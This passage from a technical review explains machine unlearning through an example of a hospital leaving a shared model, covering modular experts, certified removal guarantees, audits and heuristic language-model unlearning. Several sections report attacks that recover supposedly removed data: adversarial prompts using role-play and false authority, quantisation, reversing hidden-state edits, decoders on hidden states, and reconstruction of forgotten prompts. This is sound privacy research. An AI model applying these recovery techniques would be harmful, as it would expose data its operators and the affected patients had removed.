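| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | Yes |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 | Yes, except for the router |
| Joint training on half the data, equal compute | 46.3 | No |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 | No |

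The averaged-output model is the closest here to SISA, although it gives more weight to the models that predict the input well. FlexOlmo clearly outperformed it. FlexOlmo also did slightly better than joint training with equal compute, but 3.7 points worse than joint training with all the data and twice the compute. Separate training therefore seems to sacrifice little performance when compute is fixed, but an operator who could pool all the data and had the compute to train on it would get a better model.

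The full FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run than the public model. It has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token, while the public model has 7 billion. Each owner also has to train its own expert, and Shi and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for each one. Few hospitals have that much text or the equipment to process it.

### Two tests of FlexOlmo

To test opting out, Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news articles. The model got worse at writing news but stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. This result is useful for A to D, who want to know whether the model will still work after E leaves. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of Ai2, the non-profit research institute behind FlexOlmo, said that an owner could "opt out of the system without any major damage at inference time" (Ai2, 2025).

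But the test measured performance, not forgetting. Another language model graded how well FlexOlmo continued a news article, based on journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. The public model, which had trained without the news dataset, scored 76.0, and the full FlexOlmo scored 80.7. A model can evidently write decent news without that data, so the score is weak evidence of whether particular articles are still in the weights. The case for removal depends on the design, in which the other experts never trained on the news data.

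The extraction test is more relevant to E's patients. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and asked for ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1 per cent for a public model that had not been trained on the mathematics data, 1.6 per cent for the mathematics expert on its own, and 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with that expert included. To check that the attack worked, they ran it on a model deliberately overtrained on a small dataset, where the rate was 60 per cent.

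The 0.1 per cent is a baseline for coincidence, since some openings lead any competent model to the same continuation. Joining the expert with others reduced the leak but did not bring it down to that baseline. An outsider who holds the joined weights could try isolating one expert, so E should probably worry about the 1.6 per cent as much as the 0.7. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend that owners train their experts with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the weights.

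They do not report the joined model's extraction rate after deleting the mathematics expert. Measuring that rate would have been the natural test of removal. If the design works as described, it should fall to roughly what it would have been for the same model without the mathematics data.

### Where the separation can fail

Shi and colleagues wanted to build a model in which removing a module "guarantees complete removal" of its data, but the optional router tuning weakens that guarantee.

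Its purpose is to let the rows compete directly with one another, which they never do while the owners train separately. The owners can't pool their private data for this, so each finds public documents that resemble its own. Shi and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell an owner's documents from public ones, using 250,000 of each, and picked the public documents it rated most likely to be private. They then tuned all the router's rows together on these documents and other public text.

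If the hospitals did the same, E's records would have shaped E's classifier, which would have chosen some of the documents that changed the rows of A to D. Those rows would also have adjusted to E's expert. For example, if E's expert handled most text about a rare disorder, tuning might have lowered the other hospitals' scores on that text. Deleting E's row would not undo these changes.

The trace is probably small. In a model with FlexOlmo's dimensions, the five remaining rows would hold about 655,000 numbers across all layers, out of tens of billions of weights. E's records would have influenced those numbers only indirectly, and it is hard to see how anyone could recover a patient's record from them. But the removal is no longer exact, and the pattern of scores might reveal what E specialised in.

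To remedy this, the operator can keep a copy of the rows from before tuning. When E leaves, the operator can restore them and tune again using only the documents that A to D selected. This takes relatively little compute. Shi and colleagues used 5 billion tokens for tuning, a tenth of what they used for each expert. The hospitals could also skip tuning, which lowered the score by 1.1 points in the four-dataset comparison and by the same amount, from 52.4 to 51.3, in the full model. Either way, the operator should delete E's classifier and its list of selected documents, since both came from E's records.

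Further joint training would make E's data harder to remove. BTX, an earlier method that FlexOlmo builds on, combines separately trained models and then trains all their weights on everyone's data. E's records then influence the attention parts and every other hospital's expert, and deleting E's expert leaves most of that influence in place. The same would happen if the hospitals combined their experts without joint training and then fine-tuned the whole model on a shared set of cases.

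### Successors that share more

There is a practical reason to share more than FlexOlmo does. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that FlexOlmo's frozen shared parts worked badly for post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 when trained with the shared parts frozen and 46.4 when training also updated the parts that read and produce tokens.

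BAR lets each expert change its own copy of some shared parts, then averages the copies and trains a router on a sample of data from every domain. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, BAR's average score was 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on all the data in both post-training and an earlier stage.

If E contributed an expert to a model like this, deleting the expert would not be enough, because E's data would also have affected the averaged parts and the router. Exact removal should still be possible if the operator kept every owner's copy of the shared parts. It could then average the copies again without E's and retrain the router on data from A to D, without retraining any expert. Morrison and colleagues tested replacing experts, not removing them, but the work would be much the same. When they swapped the code expert for a better one and retrained the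 router, the code score rose by 16.5 points and the other scores barely moved.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) moves further away from separating experts by data owner. It trains 128 experts jointly and routes all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool. Groups of experts come to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or medicine without anyone labelling the data. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered performance by about one percentage point, compared with ten for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

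This kind of modularity is useful for running a large model on a small machine, but it would not help E leave. Records from all five hospitals would train the same attention parts and router, and often the same experts. Deleting the experts that E's records used most would remove some of what A to D contributed and leave some of E's contribution in place. E should therefore ask who trained each module, and on what data, before relying on a claim that the model is modular.

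### Use in practice

The clearest real use of the FlexOlmo design so far is in Denmark. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how Danish Foundation Models, which develops open Danish-language models, built on FlexOlmo because hospitals, universities and public bodies often hold Danish data they cannot share. The article does not describe any data owner leaving, and the original FlexOlmo used only stand-in datasets, so nobody seems to have tested the exit procedure with a real departing party.

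The Danish study *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily copies of an expert can spread. Each expert in FlexOlmo is about as large as a full model, which becomes impractical as more owners join. The study took six of the experts Ai2 had published, subtracted the public model's weights from each and kept a compressed version of the difference. This required neither the original data nor further training. The best combination scored 47.18, against 45.46 for the full-size experts, with less than a third of the weights.

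If the owner of one of those six datasets withdrew, Ai2 could delete the expert from its own model within minutes, but the compressed version would remain in FlexMoRE, which the Danish team developed without Ai2's involvement. Danish Foundation Models eventually wants users to download only the experts they need and run them on their own machines. A hospital that might later want to leave would be safer if the operator ran the hospital's expert centrally and never released the weights, though this would give up much of the convenience that makes the design attractive.

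## Approximate removal with a mathematical guarantee

Exact removal requires either retraining or a design the hospitals chose before training. If they trained a single set of weights, an operator that doesn't want to retrain can adjust the existing weights and add random noise. Certified unlearning provides a proven limit on how well anyone can tell the adjusted model apart from one trained without E's records.

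### What the guarantee limits

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, borrowed the form of the guarantee from differential privacy. Let U be the model after removal and V a reference model that never used the forget set. Both are random. A removal procedure gives (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every dataset, every permitted forget set and every set S of possible models,

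P(U is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(V is in S) + δ, and

P(V is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(U is in S) + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) allows a small excess over that limit. If both are zero and V is the retrained reference, this is exact unlearning. δ has to be tiny because a value of 0.00001 would permit a procedure that normally retrains perfectly but leaves the old model in place once in 100,000 runs.

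Guo and colleagues use the retrained reference as V. Other researchers run the same removal procedure on the retrained reference, with nothing to remove, and use the result as V. Their guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the model is still accurate.

The definition translates directly into a limit on tests for leftover data. Let S be all the models for which a test reports leftover data. P(V is in S) is then the test's false positive rate, and P(U is in S) is its power. The first inequality becomes

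power ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

Applying the second inequality to the models that the test reports as clean gives another limit:

power ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false positive rate).

The lower of the two applies. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
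| 5 | 99.4% |

If ε is 1, no test can have more than 13.6 per cent power, even if the tester has all the weights and unlimited computing resources. If ε is 5, the guarantee is almost useless, because it permits a test that almost always detects the leftover data. The model may still leak much less than the guarantee permits, but E would need some other reason to believe that.

The guarantee also covers only the new model. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) note in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that someone with the models from before and after a deletion can sometimes recover information about the deleted data by comparing them. Hospitals A to D may all have copies of the old model, so this is a realistic concern for E.

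### Removing data with a Newton step

Guo and colleagues remove data with a Newton step, a standard method for finding the lowest point of a curve. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. It is also the number w with the smallest total squared distance from the four values, so we can treat it as a model with one weight. To remove the 10, the operator looks at the loss on the retained values only:

(w − 1)² + (w − 2)² + (w − 3)²

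At w = 4, the gradient is 2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 12. The curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as w moves, is 2 × 3 = 6. A Newton step subtracts the gradient divided by the curvature:

new weight = 4 − 12 ÷ 6 = 2

This is exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3. One step is enough because a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the operator can calculate precisely where the gradient reaches zero.

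Other losses have curvature that changes as the weights change. Suppose a model gives every patient the same probability of illness, and its only weight is the logarithm of the odds. Five of its ten training patients were ill, so the probability is 50 per cent and the weight is 0. If two healthy patients withdraw, retraining gives 62.5 per cent and one Newton step gives 62.2. If four healthy patients withdraw, retraining gives 83.3 per cent and one Newton step gives only 79.1. The step uses the curvature at the old weight, so it is less accurate the further the weight has to move.

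A second step would reduce the gap. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that for one type of logistic regression, as the model gets larger, the error shrinks much faster after two steps than after one. But even a small gap can reveal that the removed data was used in training. Suppose one weight stays at zero unless the training data includes a disorder that only E treats. If removal reduces that weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that weight knows that E's patients were in the data.

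Noise hides this gap. Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss during the original training, which shifts the final weights by a random amount. If the possible shifts are large compared with the gap, an observer can't tell whether a weight of 0.001 came from E's patients or from the noise. The operator has to add this noise before anyone asks to leave, and the amount of noise sets a removal budget. Each removal uses some of it, and when a removal would exceed what remains, the operator retrains with fresh noise.

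They tested this on a million photographs of scenes. A network trained on other, public images turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and only a simple linear model on top of that network was trained on the scene photographs. Adding enough noise to allow more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. A removal took about half a second, compared with about two minutes to retrain the linear model.

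The hospitals could build a diagnostic model the same way, with a public medical network and a linear model trained on their records. But E would hardly need a Newton step, because it leaves only once and two minutes of retraining would remove its data exactly, without the loss of accuracy. The Newton step is more useful when individual patients withdraw every day.

### Noisy fine-tuning for deep networks

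The losses in these examples have a single lowest point, so there is one right answer to step towards. A deep network's loss has many low points, and two training runs can end far apart. The review *SoK* (2026) describes this as a key barrier to certified unlearning in deep networks. Curvature is also a practical problem because it takes a table with one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 76.9 million weights, that is about six quadrillion entries.

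Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid curvature altogether. They treat the weights as one long list and measure its length as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Their model-clipping method works as follows:

1. Shrink the existing weights if their length exceeds a set limit, then add random noise to each.
2. Take an ordinary training step on the retain set.
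3. If the weights are now longer than a radius C, shrink them to length C.
4. Add fresh noise and return to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, continue ordinary training on the retain set without noise or clipping.

To see why this removes E's influence, suppose the procedure is run once from the shared model and once from the retrained reference. After step 3, the two sets of weights are at most 2C apart, however different they were before. The noise in step 4 then makes their possible outcomes overlap. Repeating the steps hides more of the remaining difference, and in the proof δ shrinks by a constant factor each round. Step 5 can't weaken the guarantee, because it uses none of E's data.

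The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss or how the operator originally trained the model. It also covers a forget set of any size with the same amount of noise.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on small networks, with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the data at ε = 1. On photographs of everyday objects, the 20,000-weight network reached 40 per cent accuracy after 10 passes over the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50 per cent after 24 passes, compared with 30. They also tried a related method, which clips gradients instead of weights, on larger networks whose main part had been trained on public data. On a task with 100 categories, it reached 60 per cent accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. An operator who needs an accurate model may therefore save very little computation.

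The noise does more damage to larger networks. It is added to every weight, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. With the same noise per weight, it would be about 62 times longer for the 76.9-million-weight model than for the 20,000-weight one. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) tested the gradient-clipping version on a small image model. The model's accuracy fell from 88 per cent to below 20 per cent, and 300 further training steps did not restore it.

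They also argue that this kind of guarantee can't normally give high accuracy with much less computation than retraining. The proof has to show that noisy fine-tuning gives nearly the same result from any starting point, including a network with random weights. Suppose it turns the shared model into an accurate one in 1,000 steps. The guarantee then implies that 1,000 steps from random weights would do nearly as well. Training from random weights on the retain set is retraining, so retraining would also take only about 1,000 steps.

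Dolgova and Stich avoid the problem by hiding only the distance between the trained model and the retrained one, which is usually much smaller than the worst case. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time. This preserved much more accuracy, but the certificate depends on an upper limit on that distance, which they estimate in practice. If the operator underestimates how much E's data moved the weights, the certificate may not hold.

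### Rewind-to-delete

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) starts from a checkpoint instead. The operator saves the weights K steps before the original training ends and adds noise to the final model before using it. When E leaves, the operator loads the checkpoint, trains for K steps on the retain set, and adds noise again.

The checkpoint already contains some of E's influence, and the proof limits how much of it can remain. It makes three assumptions. No record's gradient may exceed a limit G, the gradient may change only gradually as the weights move (at a rate of at most L), and every training step must use the full dataset instead of a minibatch. For m deleted records out of n, the required noise is

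σ = 2 × m × G × h(K) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ (L × n × ε)

where σ is the typical size of the noise on each weight, and h(K) falls to zero as K approaches the full length of training. Rewinding further therefore reduces the noise but costs more, and rewinding all the way is retraining.

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on data from many intensive-care units, predicting whether a patient would stay longer than a week. After they removed 1 to 2 per cent of the data and added a small fixed amount of noise, the model ranked patients about as well as before, scoring 0.733 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. This is encouraging for medical models, but they trained with large minibatches, which the proof doesn't cover, and estimated G and L by sampling. An operator who offers E this certificate should have to explain how it obtained G and L.

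### Why a whole hospital is harder to remove

An operator could avoid removal procedures by training with differential privacy from the start. If the model would be nearly the same without any one record, the operator can leave it alone when that record's owner withdraws. But this protection weakens as more records leave together. If one record has a guarantee of (ε, δ), the standard group guarantee for k records is

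(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ).

Suppose ε is set at an extremely strict 0.001 per record. Over E's 20,000 records it adds up to 20, so the limit on a test's power is indistinguishable from 100 per cent. The allowance δ also grows by a factor of almost ten trillion. The model may not leak E's data, but the guarantee no longer rules it out. To give E a combined ε of 1, the operator would have to set ε at 0.00005 per record, and the extra noise could make the model useless. When Koloskova and colleagues tried this approach on the task with 100 categories, accuracy never exceeded 20 per cent, even with a combined ε of 50.

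A guarantee stated for the whole forget set avoids this accumulation, because ε is not multiplied by the number of records. Heinzler and colleagues use a definition that covers any forget set of up to m records. With m = 20,000 and ε = 1, a test of whether the new model ever used E's data has at most 13.6 per cent power at a 5 per cent false positive rate.

A larger forget set still usually requires more noise. In rewind-to-delete, the noise is proportional to m/n, so E's departure requires at least 20,000 times as much as one patient's for the same K. For a single Newton step, Guo and colleagues' worst-case limit on the error grows with the square of m, so the limit for removing all of E's records at once is about 500 million times that for one record. Removing them one at a time lowers this to roughly 20,000 times, because the operator recalculates the curvature after each removal. In their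 experiments, limits computed from the actual data were several orders of magnitude lower, but E could still exhaust a budget meant for individuals. Noisy fine-tuning needs no extra noise for a larger forget set, but only because it already adds enough to hide any starting point.

E's patients may also differ from everyone else's. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, studied deletions concentrated in particular groups of users or types of data. They found that the usual Newton step approximates retraining poorly for these deletions, and that its certificate requires excessive noise. They instead take several shorter Newton steps, each within a region where the curvature estimate is still accurate. If E runs the only clinic for a rare disorder, the operator should probably not rely on a method tested only on deletions of randomly chosen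 records.

Certified unlearning can use less noise than differential privacy because it has to hide only the removed records, not every record in the dataset. Heinzler and colleagues therefore set the noise according to how much any permitted forget set could have changed the result, given the records that actually remain.

If potassium readings can range from 0 to 10, adding 20,000 readings to the worst conceivable dataset could move the median by the full 10. But if 80,000 readings remain, adding 20,000 can move the median only to about their 37.5th or 62.5th percentile. If the remaining median is 4.0 and those percentiles are 3.85 and 4.15, the median can move by at most 0.15, so the operator needs about one sixty-seventh of the noise required for the worst case. Finding such a limit for a deep network is much harder, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute these limits efficiently.

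### Auditing the guarantees

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests whether removal procedures meet guarantees of this kind. The researchers divide the candidate forget data into batches. In each run, they randomly choose half the batches, train a model on those and the retain set, and then unlearn the chosen batches. An auditor examines only the resulting model and guesses which batches were used. The auditor has learned from earlier practice runs how the model's predictions tend to differ between used and unused batches.

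If unlearning were perfect, the auditor could guess no better than chance. The more often the auditor guesses correctly over many runs, the larger ε must be, and a formula converts the auditor's score into a lower bound on ε with 95 per cent confidence. The bound applies to the whole forget set, so it is relevant to a departing hospital.

They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with 4,500 images in the candidate forget set and 40,500 in the retain set. In one version they chose the forget set at random, and in another they drew it from largely different categories. The lower bounds on ε were:

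| Method | Proof applies to this network? | Random forget set | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning with model clipping | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | No | 81.5 | 84 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, then fine-tuning | No | 79.5 | 86 |
| Newton-style update with noise | No | 142.5 | 10 |

Rewind-to-delete also had very low bounds. The Newton-style update shows the risk of using a certified method outside its assumptions. Its proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, and this network's loss doesn't have one. Increasing the final noise tenfold reduced the bound from 142.5 to 0.2, but accuracy fell from 51 to 19 per cent.

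A bound of 80 does not necessarily mean that an outsider could identify any particular image with confidence. The auditor made 3,000 guesses per run, and by a rough calculation from the formula, getting about two thirds of them right is enough for a bound that high. The heuristic methods did better on Shakespeare's plays, where Sarmasarkar and colleagues removed the lines of 33 roles from a small text model and found bounds from 0.17 to about 16. The audit didn't cover large language models, for which heuristic methods are common.

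A high bound can refute a claimed guarantee, at least for δ = 0, the only case the main test covers, but a low bound can't confirm one because the auditor may have been too weak. For the certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used only six large batches. With ten runs, even perfect guessing would then give a bound of only about 4, compared with about 68 for 100 batches. Model clipping scored about zero even with settings that allowed an ε of 100,000, so the score is poor evidence for any particular guarantee. The rewind-to-delete model was only about 4 per cent accurate before unlearning, because full-dataset training worked badly, so it may have contained little information to remove. The case for these methods therefore depends mainly on their proofs.

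E would also struggle to use this audit in a dispute. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six batches, and the auditor needs 50 practice runs for each, plus 100 runs for the test itself, for a total of 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning. Each round took 45 minutes to an hour even for this small network. The operator would have to provide its code and the retained records, or do the runs itself under supervision. Even then, the audit would test the removal algorithm, not the model that the operator delivered. E would need separate evidence about that model, such as membership inference on E's own records.

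## Approximate removal from language models, and how it fails

The certified methods tested so far either suit small networks or greatly reduce accuracy, so research on language models relies mostly on heuristic unlearning. The operator changes the weights, or the text the model receives, until the model passes a set of tests, but nobody proves a limit on what remains of the data. Suppose the five hospitals also share a language model that they trained on discharge letters, and doctors ask it about treatments and past cases. When hospital E leaves, its letters are the forget set.

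### What the methods optimise

A language model's loss on a letter is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that came next. The simplest heuristic, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit as the probabilities approach zero. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested it along with three variations:

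- Gradient difference minimises the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set, so ordinary training on the other hospitals' letters offsets some of the damage.
- KL minimisation also raises the loss on the forget set, but penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set.
- "I don't know" training pairs each question about the forget set with a refusal, then minimises the loss on those pairs and on the retain set.

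The models often began to produce gibberish after only two passes over the forget set, even when the method also used the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO minimises

(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes each answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. If β is 1, it is only about a fiftieth as strong once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. AltPO adds a reward for plausible alternative answers, so that the model has something sensible to produce in place of the removed one.

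Other methods change the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the weights so that text from the forget set produces different hidden states, while text from the retain set produces nearly the same ones as before. LUNAR moves the hidden states for questions about the removed data towards those that normally lead to an "I don't know" answer.

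Prompt-based methods suppress what the model learned without changing its weights. In-context unlearning (ICUL) places examples with wrong answers before the user's question, and soft prompting (SPUL) places a short learned list of numbers there. Maini and colleagues regard ICUL as prompt engineering that gives no real privacy. The operator also has to keep some of E's material to write ICUL's examples.

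### TOFU and its forget-quality score

Maini and colleagues' TOFU benchmark is still widely used, including in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026). It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, all generated by GPT-4. Since the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data). The retrained reference is the same starting model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

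For each question about a removed author, the benchmark compares a paraphrase of the correct answer with several wrong answers in the same style, after adjusting for length:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the paraphrased correct answer

If these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.5 and the model assigns a higher probability to the truth. A model with no information about the author should usually give a ratio nearer to 1.

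Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained reference. D is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of the two models' ratios that fall below it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test turns D into a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, and this p-value is the forget quality. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and researchers usually treat a score below 0.05 as a failure. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested reached 0.05 on the smallest forget set.

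A high score is only an absence of evidence, so it depends on how many questions the test uses. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for n questions:

forget quality ≈ 2 × e^(−n × D²)

Suppose D is 0.2. With 40 questions, the number for two authors, forget quality is about 0.40, which passes. With 400 questions, it is about 0.0000002, which fails. If E's departure were tested with 20,000 questions, even a D of 0.014 would fail. High scores on two authors are therefore weak evidence that a whole hospital's data can be removed.

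The way researchers tune their methods is also a problem. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) chose each method's settings by a combined score for forget quality and usefulness, which requires a retrained reference model. An operator who had that model could use it instead of an approximate method, so operators who need an approximate method would have to choose settings some other way, probably with worse results.

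Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* that forget quality also depends heavily on the wording of the correct answer. After they used gradient ascent to remove two authors, the score rose from about 10^−21 to 10^−5, yet the model still reproduced removed answers in full. A score of 10^−5 still clearly fails the test, but the result shows that a rising score need not indicate forgetting.

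A stricter comparison draws 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and from a model retrained without the data, then measures the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. Retrained models that differed only in their random seeds agreed closely. When asked about the profession of one author's father, they tended to give similar guesses, such as dermatologist or photographer. None of the five unlearning methods came close to that agreement, and some left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning. The unlearned models tended to repeat a word, produce gibberish or refuse, whereas a model that had never seen the data would guess.

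### High scores and recovered answers

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether models with good scores still reveal removed facts when questioned differently. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on all 200 authors and applied six methods to the resulting model. They then tested the four methods that change the weights by asking about the two authors in the smallest forget set. They used eight styles of adversarial prompt, including rewordings, role-play and false claims of authority, and revised and retried prompts that failed.

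Combining 40 questions, eight styles and four methods produced 1,280 answers. Another language model, the judge, graded from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each one revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors removed | Forget quality, 20 authors removed | Recovery rate, 2 authors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
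| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL (soft prompt) | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL (examples in the prompt) | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

The abstract reports forget quality above 0.91 and recovery rates of 72.8 to 84.3 per cent, but the highest recovery rate was for RMU, whose forget quality was only 0.765. For the three methods with high forget quality, recovery rates were 72.8 to 75.3 per cent, or 12 to 15 percentage points below the rate for the model with no unlearning. Multiple-choice questions recovered the least, at 45 to 70 per cent. Even fairly direct questions recovered about 80 per cent.

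Some of these recoveries are hard to explain as guesses. The AltPO model correctly named the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, as one author's award. The NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing.

However, the judge was lenient. It gave a score of 0.739 to an answer that got the professions of both of an author's parents wrong, perhaps because the sentence had the same form as the correct one. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on three. The judge had counted seven of the ten as recoveries, but two of those were wrong, and it had scored one real recovery just below the threshold. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could guess from the name.

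The most important missing figure is the recovery rate for the retrained reference. A model that had never seen the two authors would also produce plausible answers, and the judge would count some of them as recoveries. If that model's recovery rate were 60 per cent, the gap between knowing the authors and guessing would be 27.5 points, and about half of it would remain after unlearning with any of the three high-scoring methods. Some information therefore seems to have survived unlearning, although the recovery rates don't measure how much.

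Plain questions in seven other languages produced far fewer recoveries, 33 in 1,116 answers, or about 3 per cent. This test used no adversarial prompts and counted overlapping words instead of using the judge, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Microsoft Research's summary of the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

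### Return after fine-tuning or compression

Removed information can also return when nobody is trying to recover it, as might happen if Hospital A fine-tunes the unlearned model on its own letters to improve it for its doctors. Cho and colleagues cite earlier research in which removed knowledge came back after further training on related or even unrelated data.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has recovered old knowledge or learned it again. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) removed news articles from a language model and then fine-tuned it for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. With SimNPO as the unlearning method, the model's score for word-for-word recall of the articles rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The model had scored 56.3 before unlearning, so at least some of the increase must have come from new learning.

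Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others that nobody could work out from the first group. The models regained at least 88 per cent of their original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. The tested facts were not in the fine-tuning data, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

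Compression can have a similar effect without any training. To run a model on cheaper hardware, operators often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 4-bit storage recovered a substantial fraction of the removed knowledge. This is probably because unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding turns both into 0.3. E should therefore ask for tests of the compressed model if doctors will use that version.

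### Repeated sampling and hidden states

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a fact missing from one answer can still appear in the next. If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 64 answers reveals it is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73 per cent.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured this on TOFU with 20 authors removed. On single answers, the original model scored 26.7 for leakage, and the unlearned models scored between 13.0 and 22.4. Over 64 answers, the original scored 84.3 and most of the unlearned models scored between 73.7 and 80.5. RMU scored 96.7, which is worse than no unlearning. Here too the main results include no retrained reference, and any model that makes 64 guesses will sometimes be right.

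They also looked for removed facts inside the models. For each layer, they trained a small decoder on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions to turn hidden states into answers, and tested it on the other 20 per cent. For one question from the news data, the NPO model output 2004, but a decoder attached three layers before the end produced the correct answer, 2005. On TOFU, almost all the methods produced models that leaked more through their hidden states than through their answers.

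This can happen because the final layer turns hidden states into words, and some of the information in them may not affect its output. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that leakage in the output can then fall to zero while the hidden states keep the information. However, the decoders may overstate how much information remains. If the researchers split an author's questions between the training and test sets, a decoder could learn about that author in training and use that in the test.

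Hidden states matter to E mainly if someone else holds the weights. Another LessWrong post, *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, reports reversing LUNAR's changes to a model's hidden states without the original model. Hospitals A to D would have the same access to any copy they downloaded.

### How unlearning can expose the leaver

A model that no longer gives the removed answers can still reveal what the operator removed. If a clinical assistant answers most questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that there was something to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example and tests the risk with three unlearning methods, three language models and three datasets.

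The attack used only the models' text answers. When the forget set concerned a single person or pair, the attack identified that person or pair in every case. It also reconstructed an average of 86 to 95 per cent of the removed questions, depending on the dataset, although between a third and two fifths of the questions it listed had not been removed. Hiding the answers well gave little protection. On one dataset, NPO left no measurable overlap between the model's answers and the removed ones, but the attack still reconstructed 96 per cent of the removed questions.

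The attack assumes that the removed person also appears in the retained data, as a patient treated at both A and E would. For such a patient, E's departure could draw attention to the diagnosis recorded in the letters. It is less clear how well the attack would work on a forget set of thousands of patients, but a pattern of refusals about E's specialities could at least show that E had left.

Retraining avoids this trace because the retrained model has no special response to questions about the removed data. AltPO is meant to imitate this by training the model to give plausible alternative answers. This does no harm when the data is about fictional authors, but applying it to patient data would train the model to make false medical claims about real people.

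### A method that matches retraining on average

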